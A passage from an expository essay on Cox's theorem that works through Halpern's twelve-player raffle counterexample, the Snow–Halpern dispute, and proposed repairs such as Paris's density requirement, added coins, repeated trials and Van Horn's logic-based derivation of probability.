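| Green | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10^4) | 19 × 10^4 |
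| Blue | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10^8) | 19 × 10^8 |
| Gold | 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10^18) | 19 × 10^18 |

The ordinary probability that a player has won is her share of the tickets still in contention. For example, if the winner is known to be player 1 or player 2, player 1 has won with probability 3/5, because she holds three of their five tickets.

The agent's plausibilities are these probabilities, with one exception. Whenever its information leaves all three Gold players in contention, it reasons as if player 10 held (3 − δ) × 10^18 tickets and player 11 held (2 + δ) × 10^18, where δ is a very small positive number. If the information rules out at least one Gold player, the agent uses the true numbers.

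So if the agent learns that Gold has won, it gives a plausibility of (3 − δ)/19 to player 10, (2 + δ)/19 to player 11 and 14/19 to player 12. If it learns that the winner is player 10 or player 11, it gives 3/5 to player 10 and 2/5 to player 11.

Given any one body of information, the agent's plausibilities for the players add up to 1, and its plausibility for a group of players is the sum of its plausibilities for the members. The negation requirement therefore holds with S(x) = 1 − x. This agent's plausibilities for exclusive propositions add, unlike those of the agent at the racecourse.

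### Two groupings, two results

Halpern writes the conditional plausibility first in F, so that F(3/5, 5/11) combines a plausibility of 3/5 for A given B with a plausibility of 5/11 for B. Each team fixes one value of F:

- In Red, player 1 has 3/5 of the tickets that she and player 2 hold, and the two of them have 5/11 of the team's tickets. Player 1 has 3/11 of the team's tickets, so F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11.
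- In Green, player 4 has 5/11 of the tickets that she and player 5 hold, and the two of them have 11/19 of the team's tickets. Player 4 has 5/19 of the team's tickets, so F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19.
- In Blue, player 7 has 3/11 of the tickets that she and player 8 hold, and the two of them have 11/19 of the team's tickets. Player 7 has 3/19 of the team's tickets, so F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.
- In Gold, player 10 has 3/5 of the tickets that she and player 11 hold, and the two of them have 5/19 of the team's tickets. Here the agent's exception applies, so F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

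Now combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in the two possible groupings:

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

The results differ, so no F that fits the agent's beliefs is associative, even if F is neither smooth nor increasing.

So no change of scale can turn F into multiplication. Suppose that some scale w did. Blue's tickets would then require w(3/19) = w(3/11) w(11/19). By Red's tickets, w(3/11) = w(3/5) w(5/11), and by Green's, w(5/11) w(11/19) = w(5/19). Substituting these gives w(3/19) = w(3/5) w(5/19), which by Gold's tickets equals w((3 − δ)/19). So w would have to give 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 the same value, which no order-preserving change of scale can do. Halpern's proof also rules out changes of scale that don't preserve order, provided that they map the numbers from 0 to 1 one-to-one onto that same range.

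### Why a smooth, increasing F still fits

The conjunction requirement makes F associative only for triples that come from a single chain of nested propositions, and none of the agent's chains yields 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19.

Red yields 3/5 for player 1 within the pair of players 1 and 2, and 5/11 for that pair within the team. To yield 11/19 as well, the chain would need a larger group made up of Red's 11 tickets and exactly eight others, but every player outside Red holds at least 50,000. Green yields 5/11 and 11/19, but its chain ends with player 4 alone. To yield 3/5 as well, it would need a smaller possibility with 3/5 of the plausibility of a win for player 4, and the raffle doesn't divide that win any further.

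The conflict would appear if the raffle had a fifth team whose four players held 3, 2, 6 and 8 tickets, and the agent judged them by those numbers. The agent's plausibilities would then include the chain 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The plausibility that the player with three tickets had won, given that her team had, would have to be (3 − δ)/19 by one grouping and 3/19 by the other. No F can give both values. The agent meets the conjunction requirement only because its raffle has no such team.

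A chain of three nested groups puts each player in one of four positions: in all three groups, in the larger two, in the largest alone or in none. So there are 4^12 chains, or about 16.8 million, and they fix F for at most that many pairs of inputs. Between those pairs, F can take any values that keep it smooth and increasing. Problems could arise at the pairs themselves only if two chains with the same inputs needed different results, or if a result failed to rise when an input did.

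The powers of ten prevent conflicting results. If every team's tickets were on the same scale, players 1, 2 and 12 would hold 3, 2 and 14 tickets. As a group they would require F(3/5, 5/19) to be 3/19, whereas Gold requires it to be (3 − δ)/19. Because player 12 instead holds 14 × 10^18 tickets, players 1 and 2 have a negligible share of that group, and the conflict disappears. Halpern says the exact weights are not particularly important. The construction depends on the fractions the teams share, such as the 5/11 in both Red and Green.

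To keep F increasing, Halpern makes δ so small that whenever one proposition is strictly more probable than another by the true ticket numbers, the agent also finds it strictly more plausible. Such a δ exists because twelve players produce only finitely many probabilities. An F that fits all the agent's beliefs can then be infinitely differentiable, which is more than Cox asked for, and strictly increasing as long as neither input is 0. The order of its inputs doesn't matter, and combining any value with certainty leaves that value unchanged.

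Assuming at the outset that plausibilities add would not have saved the theorem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made that assumption in a proof of 1949, which Halpern examines because the gap is easier to see there. If two propositions exclude each other, a reasoner can combine each with a third proposition and add the results, or add first and then combine. In the order of inputs that Halpern uses, this gives

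F(x, z) + F(y, z) = F(x + y, z).

If the equation holds for all values with x + y no greater than 1, and F has a slope everywhere, then F must be proportional to its first input. Since F(1, z) = z, F(x, z) must equal xz, which is the product rule. The agent satisfies everything that Reichenbach stated as an assumption, and its plausibilities satisfy his equation wherever they provide values for it. In Gold, for example, F(3/5, 5/19) and F(2/5, 5/19) are (3 − δ)/19 and (2 + δ)/19, which add up to 5/19, as the equation requires. But the product rule would make F(3/5, 5/19) equal to 3/19, not (3 − δ)/19. The equation must therefore fail for some values that don't occur among the agent's plausibilities.

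### What is wrong with the agent

Each of the agent's distributions is a proper probability distribution, but together they are inconsistent. When the agent knows only that Gold has won, it favours player 10 over player 11 by 3 − δ to 2 + δ. If it then learns that player 12 has lost, the product rule requires it to keep this ratio and give player 10 a plausibility of (3 − δ)/5. The agent instead gives her 3/5, so news that only eliminates player 12 slightly raises player 10's plausibility relative to player 11's.

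An opponent can turn this mismatch into money if the agent uses its plausibilities as betting prices. Suppose that the agent knows Gold has won and accepts three bets:

1. It sells a ticket that pays £1 if player 10 wins. The price is £(3 − δ)/19, its plausibility for player 10 given that Gold has won.
2. It buys a ticket that pays £1 if player 10 wins, with a full refund if player 12 wins. The price is £3/5, its plausibility for player 10 given that the winner is player 10 or 11.
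3. It buys a ticket that pays £3/5 if player 10 or player 11 wins. Its plausibility for that is 5/19, so the price is 3/5 of £5/19, or £3/19.

Its gains and losses, in pounds, are:

| Bet | Player 10 wins | Player 11 wins | Player 12 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3 − δ)/19 − 1 | (3 − δ)/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |
| 2 | 2/5 | −3/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/5 − 3/19 | 3/5 − 3/19 | −3/19 |
| Total | −δ/19 | −δ/19 | −δ/19 |

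If player 12 wins, for instance, the agent keeps the £(3 − δ)/19 from the ticket it sold, gets its £3/5 back and loses the £3/19. The agent ends up £δ/19 poorer whoever wins.

The opponent doesn't need to wait to learn that Gold has won. With all twelve players in contention, the agent divides by the total number of tickets, which is only slightly more than 19 × 10^18. The same three bets then cost the agent almost exactly δ/19 in each of the twelve cases. The refund in bet 2 is essential because it brings in a plausibility based on different information. If every bet used prices based on the same information, without refunds, the opponent could not exploit the agent.

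The sure-loss argument therefore rules out this agent, which satisfies Cox's requirements without density. This is an advantage of the sure-loss argument for anyone interested in a small, fixed set of propositions, provided the agent is willing to bet at its plausibilities.

The loss is tiny, however, because δ must be too small to reverse any comparison. Players 8 and 9 hold exactly 16/19 of Blue's tickets. Players 11 and 12 hold 16/19 of Gold's, but slightly less than 16/19 of the tickets held by Gold and player 2 together, because player 2 adds two tickets. The agent overestimates players 11 and 12 by δ × 10^18 tickets, and it keeps them behind the Blue pair only if δ is below about 1.7 × 10^−18. It therefore misplaces fewer than two of player 10's three quintillion tickets. An opponent would need stakes of more than £10^17 to win a penny from it. At the sixteen or so digits that computers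 usually store, these plausibilities are indistinguishable from the true probabilities.

The example therefore shows that an agent can meet Cox's other requirements without following the rules of probability exactly. It doesn't show that such an agent could depart from those rules enough to matter. Halpern conjectured that every system satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to one isomorphic to probability, but he didn't know how best to define "close".

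### Did Cox already exclude the example?

Halpern first presented the example at a conference in 1996. In *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, Snow (1998) replied that Cox had assumed F is associative for all values, and that this assumption defeats the example. Halpern still charged in the 1999 journal version of his article that Cox had missed the problem. Snow then wrote to a mailing list that the assumption is on page 6 of Cox's 1946 article, in the second column, immediately after equation (8). A colleague of his had been criticized for relying on the theorem while its correctness seemed to be in dispute, and Snow wanted to remove what he called an "unwarranted cloud".

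Halpern answered in May 1999 that he was embarrassed to admit that Snow was right, but he thought this changed neither his technical results nor their interpretation. He had shown that a certain list of assumptions was too weak to imply the rules of probability. He had believed the list was Cox's, and it was at least as strong as the lists in many other papers that claimed to prove the theorem. He added that Cox did not state the assumption explicitly in his 1978 paper. Snow replied three days later that Cox no longer needed it by 1978, because he now explained the rules of probability as relationships among variables and had plainly stated the range and density of the values they could take. Snow also called the episode the "false counterexample incident".

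Snow was right that the agent is not a counterexample to Cox's theorem, which assumes associativity for all values, so the title of Halpern's article overstates his result. But the agent is a counterexample to other versions of the theorem that readers had also been relying on, as Halpern said. He names three, by Heckerman (1988), by Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), and by Aleliunas (1988). All three come from research on artificial intelligence, where the propositions of interest are often finite in number.

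The remaining disagreement is about whether the extra assumption is reasonable. Halpern replies that the assumption makes matters worse for the theorem, because Cox derives multiplication from associativity without using the conjunction requirement. A reader who grants the assumption therefore gets most of the product rule without any argument from the meaning of "and".

In the raffle, the assumption determines how two of the agent's beliefs compare by using a chain that the agent doesn't have. Associativity for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 would force F(3/5, 5/19) to equal F(3/11, 11/19), so the agent would have to find player 10 exactly as plausible in Gold as player 7 in Blue. An engineer who didn't know which propositions a machine would meet might accept this requirement, because without it the agent's way of combining plausibilities would fail if the fifth team entered. Halpern sees no clear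 reason for someone interested only in these twelve players to restrict how F behaves on values that never arise.

Snow thought the assumption supports features that set Cox's work apart from more restrictive arguments for probability. He conceded that anyone who denies a premise may deny the conclusion, and claimed only that Cox's conclusion follows from premises "plainly acceptable to him". That defends Cox's logic but gives nobody else a reason to accept the premises.

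The example is more awkward for Jaynes, who wanted every problem to start from a finite set of propositions and allowed infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) calls this his "Finite-Sets Policy" and contrasts it with Halpern's result, which shows that a lemma in Jaynes's proof can hold only if a particular set is infinite. His proof therefore has a gap for any single finite problem, the kind he thought fundamental.

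Halpern asked what his results implied about the use of probability and answered "Not much". He thought that Cox's justification was weaker and applied far more narrowly than people had believed, but he did not suggest abandoning probability. His conclusion is fair, because the agent in his example can be defended only as long as no fifth team enters, so its way of reasoning is hardly a serious alternative to probability.

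### The failure of Fine's theorem

The same agent is a counterexample to a theorem in a 1973 book by Terrence Fine, who started from comparisons instead of numbers. Fine ranked propositions given information, as in "rain given clouds is at least as probable as frost given a clear sky". His main conditions were that any two of these can be compared, that the ranking is transitive, and that a conjunction moves up the ranking when its parts do. He claimed that some assignment of numbers then agrees with the ranking and has an associative F. Halpern took the ranking from his agent's plausibilities and showed that it meets these conditions. Any numbers that agree with this ranking must be equal wherever the agent's plausibilities are equal. The teams therefore still share the same values and the two groupings still lead to different results, so no choice of numbers allows an associative F.

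Fine originally required that no two propositions used as information exclude each other, but the four teams do exclude one another. Halpern thought this requirement too strict for an idea meant to generalise probability, and in 1995 Fine suggested to him that it might be better to exclude only information equivalent to an impossibility. With that change, the example applies as it stands.

Researchers in other fields have made the same kind of mistake. In 1981, Falmagne described one in a model of how people choose between options, and he knew of at least two more in the psychological literature.

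## What must be added to make the theorem true?

The logician J. B. Paris published a complete proof of Cox's theorem in 1994, two years before Halpern first presented the example of the twelve players. In 1999 Halpern called Paris's proof the only correct and rigorous one he knew of that states all its hypotheses clearly. Paris closed the gap with the density requirement, and other writers have looked for an assumption that is easier to accept and would also close it.

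### Paris's density requirement

Paris assumes that plausibilities run from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain, that S is decreasing, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing whenever neither input is 0. He then adds density. For any three numbers α, β and γ between 0 and 1, and any margin ε above 0, the agent must have nested propositions U₁, U₂, U₃ and U₄, each entailing the one before, such that

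- the plausibility of U₂ given U₁ is within ε of γ
- the plausibility of U₃ given U₂ is within ε of β
- the plausibility of U₄ given U₃ is within ε of α.

Halpern accepts the other assumptions as reasonable for anyone who already agrees that plausibilities are numbers. He objects only to the density assumption, which Paris himself admitted was not very appealing.

Two fair dice show how strong the density requirement is. They have 36 equally plausible outcomes, so no plausibility lies strictly between 0 and 1/36. The dice also lack any chain of four nested groups of outcomes in which each group has a plausibility close to 0.2 given the one before. The last group would contain about 0.008 of the outcomes in the first, which is less than one outcome even if the first group contains all 36. A player who assigns ordinary probabilities to the dice therefore fails the density requirement, although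 her beliefs need no rescaling. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, a preprint by Alexander Terenin and David Draper, uses the dice to argue for a different assumption.

The values must occur together in chains, so it isn't enough for each to occur somewhere among the agent's beliefs. In the raffle, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 all occur, but never in one chain. Aczél assumed in 1966 that plausibilities take every value in some interval. Halpern points out that this could mean that each value belongs to some proposition on some information or, more strongly, that each value belongs to some proposition whatever the information is. The stronger reading yields every chain, because the agent can pick U₂ inside U₁ with plausibility γ, then U₃ inside U₂ with plausibility β, and so on. But it also means that the agent can divide every possibility, however small, in any ratio.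 In later work with Daróczy, Aczél required nonatomicity, which rules out indivisible possibilities, and Halpern notes that this is stronger than density.

An agent can meet the density requirement using only fractions, without a plausibility for every real number, because there is a fraction as close as one likes to any real number. But it cannot meet the requirement with a finite number of grades of belief.

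### Assuming the equations for all values

Density was needed only to extend the equations for F and S to all values. Halpern's Theorem 3 drops density and assumes the extended equations instead. F must be associative everywhere, and S must satisfy both of its equations everywhere on the scale where F is multiplication. The theorem then covers dice, raffles and every other finite domain. It excludes the agent in the raffle, because no associative F fits that agent's beliefs. Snow's defence of Cox concerned associativity, but Halpern doubts that associativity is enough, because deriving the sum rule also requires the equations for S.

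The price of this repair becomes clear if one runs the argument backwards. Suppose that some change of scale g turns an agent's plausibilities into probabilities. In a finite domain the agent has only finitely many plausibilities, so one can draw g as a continuous rising curve through finitely many points. The functions

F(x, y) = g⁻¹(g(x) g(y)) and S(x) = g⁻¹(1 − g(x))

then fit all the agent's beliefs, and on the scale g they satisfy the extended equations everywhere. So in a finite domain, suitable functions exist exactly when the agent is isomorphic to probability. Theorem 3 is true, but anyone who doubts its conclusion has the same grounds for doubting its assumption.

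Nir Friedman suggested to Halpern a condition on only the beliefs an agent actually has. Apart from certainty and impossibility, no two of the agent's plausibilities may be equal. The raffle breaks this condition because player 1 and player 10 each have a plausibility of 3/5 within a pair. Friedman only conjectured that the condition is sufficient. It would also exclude anyone who finds heads and tails equally plausible.

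### Adding fair coins

Halpern's Theorem 4 keeps the agent's original domain finite but requires that the agent could extend its beliefs to a larger one. The larger domain usually adds fair coins unrelated to the original question. If some extension meets Paris's assumptions, with the same F and S throughout, the agent's original beliefs are isomorphic to probability. Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in 1954 to justify one of his axioms about preference, and Halpern finds essentially the same approach in Snow's 1998 reply.

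One coin adds a plausibility of 1/2, and n coins add the multiples of 1/2ⁿ. Ten coins can land in 1,024 sequences. If the agent learns that the result is one of a particular 1,000, nested groups of 100, 10 and 1 of those sequences give the chain 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, because each group is a tenth of the one before. Other groups within the same 1,000 give every other triple of tenths above 0. Twenty coins have more than a million sequences, enough for every triple of hundredths, and thirty have more than a billion, enough for every triple of thousandths. Each further decimal place requires ten more coins, so density requires an unlimited supply of them.

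The agent in the raffle runs into a problem with five coins, which have 32 possible sequences. Suppose the agent learns that the result is one of a particular 19, and considers a group of five of these and a smaller group of three within the five. If it counts sequences in the ordinary way, the five have a plausibility of 5/19, the three have 3/5 given the five, and the three have 3/19 overall. In Halpern's order of inputs, this requires F(3/5, 5/19) to be 3/19. Within the Gold team, the same agent needs F(3/5, 5/19) to be (3 − δ)/19, so no function F can meet both requirements.

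Unusual beliefs about coins, such as giving (3 − δ)/19 to the three sequences as well, cannot save the agent's F if the extended beliefs are dense and F is continuous. The conjunction requirement makes F associative on every chain in the extended domain. Some of those chains have values arbitrarily close to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, so by continuity F is associative there too. But with the raffle's four teams, F gives different results for the two groupings of those numbers, so no extension can be dense and keep F continuous.

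Halpern objects that Theorem 4 requires an agent to extend its beliefs to events it was never interested in, and requires Paris's assumptions to still hold there. Extending the beliefs is a modest requirement, since anyone who can wonder whether it will rain can also wonder whether it will rain and a coin will land heads. Requiring the assumptions to hold is harder to justify, because an agent may have a rule that works for every question it has faced and no opinion about whether the rule would still work with a thousand coins. But if the rule fails after five coins, the failure at least concerns propositions that the agent can understand and might one day care about, whereas the equations in Theorem 3 can fail at values that none of its beliefs will ever take.

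### Is a finite number of coins enough?

An engineer may reply that no machine needs infinitely many coins, because a rich finite domain is dense enough in practice. Fourteen coins are enough to test this claim.

There are 16,384 possible sequences. Suppose the agent measures the plausibility of a group of sequences by its share of those still possible, and learns that the result is one of a particular 10,000. For any whole numbers i and j from 1 to 100, it can consider a group of 100j of these 10,000 sequences and a smaller group of ij within it. The larger group has plausibility j/100, and the smaller has plausibility i/100 given the larger and ij/10,000 overall. So F(i/100, j/100) is exactly the product of its inputs at all 10,000 pairs.

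Because F is increasing, its values at those pairs bound its values between them. For example, F(0.605, 0.263) must lie between 0.60 × 0.26 = 0.156 and 0.61 × 0.27 = 0.1647, and multiplication gives about 0.159. The widest gap between such bounds is 0.0199, so F is within 0.02 of multiplication everywhere. In the same way, S is within 0.0001 of 1 − x. With twenty coins, the margin for F falls to 0.002. This argument doesn't assume continuity or an infinite domain. The same bounds apply to the agent's beliefs about rain, horses and diseases, as long as those beliefs share F and S with its beliefs about coins.

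The engineer is therefore largely right, and the calculation gives some support to Halpern's conjecture that every system meeting Cox's assumptions is close to one isomorphic to probability. But with fourteen coins, plausibilities of 0.001 and 0.002 could combine to anything between 0 and 0.0001, although their product is 0.000002. An engineer who wants to know how likely two rare faults are to coincide would need about forty coins, enough to fix F at intervals of about a millionth. Even if F is close to multiplication, small errors can build up when an agent combines dozens of propositions, so the whole system may not be close to a probability function. The calculation also does not help with an agent that has no beliefs about anything as finely divided as fourteen coins. For that agent there is only Halpern's conjecture, which he offered without proof.

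### One rule for every domain

An agent may face a raffle on Monday and a medical diagnosis on Tuesday without ever considering the two together. Halpern's Theorem 5 covers this case. It assumes that the agent uses the same F and S in every domain, and that every triple of values can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a chain in some domain. Each domain can be finite if there are infinitely many of them. A single change of scale then turns the agent's plausibilities into probabilities in every domain.

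To see how this excludes the agent in the raffle, suppose it also reasons about a second raffle with 19 tickets, one per person. Five of the people belong to one family, and three of those five are sisters. Ordinary counting makes F(3/5, 5/19) equal to 3/19, so the agent would need a different F for the second raffle than for the first.

Halpern's reason for a uniform rule is that a plausibility of 1/2 should express the same strength of belief in every domain. An agent that reported ordinary probabilities for horses and squared probabilities for trains would break this rule. If it gave a win a plausibility of 0.25, it would give no win 0.75, but if it gave a late train 0.25, it would also give a punctual one 0.25. The agent would still be reasoning by probability in each domain, but nobody could compare its beliefs across the two without knowing which scale it used for each.

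Halpern thinks Theorem 5 rests on perhaps the most reasonable of the extra assumptions, and that this assumption suits Jaynes, who started every problem from a finite set and reached infinite sets only as limits. Taking such a limit makes sense only if plausibility means the same thing at every stage. The assumption also suits the designer of a general-purpose machine, who can't know which problems the machine will be used for. There is much less reason to impose it on a device that only ever monitors one boiler for the same four faults. The device will never be used in a second domain, so whether its F would be the same there doesn't affect anything it does.

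### Splitting a case or repeating a draw

The missing chain can also be built within the raffle. Green gives the ratios 5/11 and 11/19, but the chain stops at player 4 because her win is a single indivisible case in the raffle. Suppose that three fifths of her tickets are white and the rest are yellow. "Player 4 wins with a white ticket" then extends the chain to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and the agent gets (3 − δ)/19 by one grouping and 3/19 by the other. The agent could keep its F only by excluding propositions about ticket colour.

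Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin built a version of the theorem on refinement, the splitting of cases into finer ones. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* describes their assumptions as similar to density but philosophically more natural in certain settings. Their conclusion also differs from Cox's. In *What is the plausibility of probability?*, Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) show that a certain kind of plausibility space has a unique embedding in a minimal ordered field, which is a number system with addition, multiplication, division and an order. The real numbers are one ordered field, but others contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They take this to mean that every rational method of handling uncertainty must use sets of probability distributions whose values may include infinitesimals, though they add that the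 mathematics alone does not establish this claim. An agent that accepted it could consider a comet strike possible but less plausible than any finite run of heads, which no agent can do with real-valued probabilities if it gives the coin its usual chances.

The preprint by Terenin and Draper replaces density with repetition. If an agent has beliefs about one trial of an experiment, it must be able to extend them to two independent trials, with

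(A on the first trial and B on the second) = F[(A on the first), (B on the second)].

Suppose the raffle is drawn three times, and the agent knows that player 1 or 2 won the first draw, Red won the second and Green won the third. It considers the proposition that player 1 won the first draw, player 1 or 2 won the second, and player 4 or 5 won the third. The separate plausibilities are 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Since the draws are independent, the agent can start by combining either the first two numbers or the last two, and it again gets two different answers for the same proposition. Allowing repetition therefore rules out this agent after three draws, without assuming an infinite domain or continuity.

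The preprint makes the stronger claim that repetition can fully replace density. It also claims to prove that F is continuous and strictly increasing, which Paris had to assume. The proof relies on an axiom that if propositions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on grow towards A, their plausibilities must rise towards that of A. In a finite domain, any such sequence stops changing after finitely many steps, so the axiom requires only that no proposition be more plausible than one it entails. That does not make F continuous or strictly increasing.

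Because of this gap, the agent at the racecourse, which gives 1/2 to everything that is neither certain nor impossible, is a counterexample. Its F returns the smaller of the two inputs, and its S is 1 − x. After two races, "Ash wins the first and Birch wins the second" is neither certain nor impossible, so the agent gives it 1/2, which is also the smaller of 1/2 and 1/2. The same holds for any finite number of races. The agent meets all five of the preprint's axioms, but no change of scale turns its plausibilities into probabilities. To recover the theorem, one has to restore the assumption of strict increase.

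Relying on repetition also raises a philosophical problem, because Cox wanted to derive the rules of probability from notions that did not depend on an ensemble, an imagined collection of repeated cases. Van Horn observes that Bayesians apply probability to events that cannot be repeated, whereas orthodox statistics applies it only to long-run frequencies. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as a second trial of whether Beethoven ever met Berlioz. Coins avoid this difficulty because the agent can toss as many as it likes alongside a question that arises only once.

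Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, takes up a different form of the proposal. He objects that density excludes even a single coin toss, and he wants to apply Cox's requirements to an experiment repeated indefinitely. He constructs the propositions for such an experiment, including for quantum systems, where the ordinary laws of "and" and "or" fail. There are always infinitely many of these propositions, so he argues that density has "a greater chance of being satisfied". But he leaves the analogue of Cox's theorem to work in progress, and infinitely many propositions may still have only a few plausibilities among them, since the agent at the racecourse can think about endless races and still use only 0, 1/2 and 1.

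### Agents with few grades of belief

Halpern notes that every correct version of the theorem he knows of rules out degrees of belief that come in only finitely many grades. Many people seem to reason with such grades. A doctor, for example, may sort diagnoses into only five: impossible, unlikely, as likely as not, likely and certain.

Her five grades conflict with strict increase when she considers repeated events. Suppose she thinks she is unlikely to win a raffle. Winning two independent raffles must then be less plausible than winning one, because F(x, x) < F(x, 1) = x. Winning three must be less plausible still, and no number of wins is impossible. Her only grade below "unlikely" is reserved for the impossible, so she already has no grade for winning two.

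Rounding doesn't solve the problem. An agent that multiplies its plausibilities and rounds each result to two decimals has 101 possible values. Given a chain of 0.34, 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.14 from the first pair and then 0.06. If it starts with the second pair, it gets 0.16 and then 0.05. It has given one proposition two plausibilities, so it breaks the conjunction requirement even on the propositions it already has, without adding a coin.

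So an agent with few grades has to reject either the extension or strict increase. Refusing to think about further raffles is hard to defend, since they are no harder to understand than the first. The doctor would do better to accept the new propositions but deny that each needs its own grade, so that winning one raffle and winning two are both graded "unlikely".

Such coarse grades can lose her money if they guide her choices. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays £100 if she wins the first raffle, and someone offers to exchange it for one that pays £100 if she wins both. She finds winning the first and winning both equally plausible, so she has no reason to refuse. But the exchange can never gain her anything, and it costs her £100 if she wins only the first. She therefore has a reason to want finer grades, though only where the stakes justify the trouble of making the distinction. That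 reason depends on bets, which Cox's argument was meant to do without.

She could also keep her five grades and break ties by preferring to bet on event B over event A whenever A can happen only if B does. This would protect her from the exchange, but she would then rank propositions more finely than her plausibilities do, and a single number for each proposition would no longer describe what she believes.

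## Can probability be derived without assuming that plausibility is a number?

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, derived probability from four requirements without assuming that plausibilities are numbers. Every earlier version of the theorem needed that assumption, which Halpern called strong because it commits an agent to ranking any two propositions, however unrelated. The doctor who breaks ties between her five grades ranks one proposition below another whenever the first implies the second but not the reverse, and a similar rule is one of Van Horn's requirements. But his theorem also fixes the value of every probability, which Cox never tried to do.

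### Four requirements taken from logic

In classical logic, a premise X makes a proposition A certain, makes it impossible or leaves it open. Van Horn wants a plausibility (A|X) that assigns values to the open cases, but he doesn't specify what kind of values. A and X are formulas, built with "and", "or" and "not" from symbols that stand for simple propositions. X has to contain everything the agent knows that is relevant to the question. Van Horn compares the plausibility function to computer code whose only input is A and X, as two strings of text. Such code has no way to determine whether the symbol r stands for rain or for a rise in interest rates.

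Van Horn's first three requirements are that certain changes to the proposition A or the premise X, which never affect what follows logically, must not affect plausibility either. The fourth is that plausibility must preserve a ranking that logic already contains.

- *Equivalence*: if X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent given X, then (A|X) = (B|Y).
- *Definition*: a new abbreviation changes nothing. If the symbol s does not occur in A, X or E, then (A|X) = (A|(s ↔ E) and X), where s ↔ E means that s is true exactly when E is.
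- *Irrelevance*: unrelated information changes nothing. If Y can be true and has no symbol in common with A or X, then (A|X) = (A|Y and X).
- *Strictness*: if X entails "if A then B" but does not entail "if B then A", then (A|X) < (B|X).

The first is a slightly stronger form of the equivalence requirement and still assumes classical logic. Strictness assumes only a partial order, in which one plausibility may be neither higher than, lower than, nor equal to another.

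The agent at the racecourse meets the first three requirements. It fails strictness because it gives 1/2 to both "Ash will win" and "Ash or Birch will win", although the first entails the second and the second does not entail the first. Any agent with a fixed number of grades also fails strictness. For example, five grades are not enough for six propositions that each entail the next without being equivalent to it.

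In a comment on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, the post in which Van Horn announced the theorem, a reader objected that strictness is "a pretty strong assumption" because it gives every logically possible world a plausibility above zero. The reply was that an agent whose information doesn't rule out a world has no basis for giving it zero. This is convincing when there are finitely many possibilities, but less so for an agent that wants to treat all positive whole numbers alike, because it has to give each of them probability 0.

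### Turning a question into an urn

Let r be "it will rain" and w be "it will be windy". Suppose an agent knows only that at least one of them is true. The agent wants to know how plausible r is given "r or w". The premise leaves three possibilities: rain and wind, rain alone, and wind alone. Van Horn's proof takes four steps.

1. Define a symbol for each possibility: t₁ for "r and w", t₂ for "r and not w", and t₃ for "w and not r". By the definition requirement, adding these definitions to the premise changes nothing.
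2. Given the enlarged premise, r is true exactly when "t₁ or t₂" is. By equivalence, the agent can ask about "t₁ or t₂" instead.
3. The enlarged premise is logically equivalent to another one: exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true, r is short for "t₁ or t₂", and w is short for "t₁ or t₃". The agent can exchange one premise for the other.
4. Now r and w occur only as abbreviations, so the definition requirement allows the agent to delete them.

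This leaves the plausibility of "t₁ or t₂" given that exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true. It doesn't involve the weather and is equivalent to the plausibility of drawing a marked ball from an urn of three balls, two of which are marked.

The same steps reduce any question to an urn. A truth assignment makes each symbol true or false, and the urn contains one ball for every assignment that fits the premise. A ball is marked if A also holds under its assignment. Which balls are marked doesn't matter, because the agent can rename a symbol by defining a new one with the same meaning and deleting the old one. The plausibility of A given the premise therefore depends only on the number of marked balls, M, and the total number of balls, N.

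The irrelevance requirement lets an agent compare urns of different sizes. Suppose one urn has 2 marked balls out of 3 and another has 5 out of 7. Add to the first premise the unrelated fact that exactly one of seven other symbols is true. Each case splits into seven, so the urn now has 14 marked balls out of 21. An unrelated choice among three turns the second urn into 15 out of 21. Neither addition changes the plausibility of drawing a marked ball. In an urn of 21, "one of the first 14" entails "one of the first 15" but not the reverse, so by strictness the first is less plausible. The agent must therefore rank 2 out of 3 below 5 out of 7. The same method ranks any two fractions, so any two plausibilities are comparable, although Van Horn never assumed this.

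Up to a change of scale, then, the only plausibility function that meets the four requirements is

p(A|X) = (number of truth assignments that satisfy both A and X)/(number that satisfy X).

In the example, rain has probability 2/3. The sum and product rules follow from counting. If B holds for K of the N balls, and A also holds for M of those K, then M/N = K/N × M/K, which is the product rule. Van Horn also checks that counting meets all four requirements, so the requirements don't contradict one another.

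Laplace defined probability as the ratio of favourable cases to possible cases, provided that nothing makes us expect one case more than another. Critics found this circular, because "equally possible" seemed to mean "equally probable". Van Horn derives the ratio as a theorem, and his cases are the truth assignments that the premise allows.

### What does the work of the missing assumptions

| Cox's requirement | What replaces it in Van Horn's proof |
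|---|---|
| Plausibilities are real numbers, so any two are comparable | Irrelevance brings two urns to a common size, and strictness then ranks them |
| A fixed function S for negation | Counting: if M of N balls carry a mark, N − M do not |
| A fixed, continuous F for conjunction | Counting the balls for "A and B" among the balls for B |
| F is strictly increasing | Strictness |
| Density | One plausibility function for all problems, with an endless supply of symbols |

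The replacement for density resembles the extra coins and the uniform rule in Halpern's repairs. Van Horn thinks Halpern's counterexample depends on letting each problem have its own plausibility function. Under a single function, the agent in the raffle breaks the requirements when its premise lists the tickets one by one. Player 7's share of Blue and player 10's share of Gold then both reduce to 3 balls out of 19, so their plausibilities must be equal. The agent, however, assigns player 10 a slightly lower plausibility.

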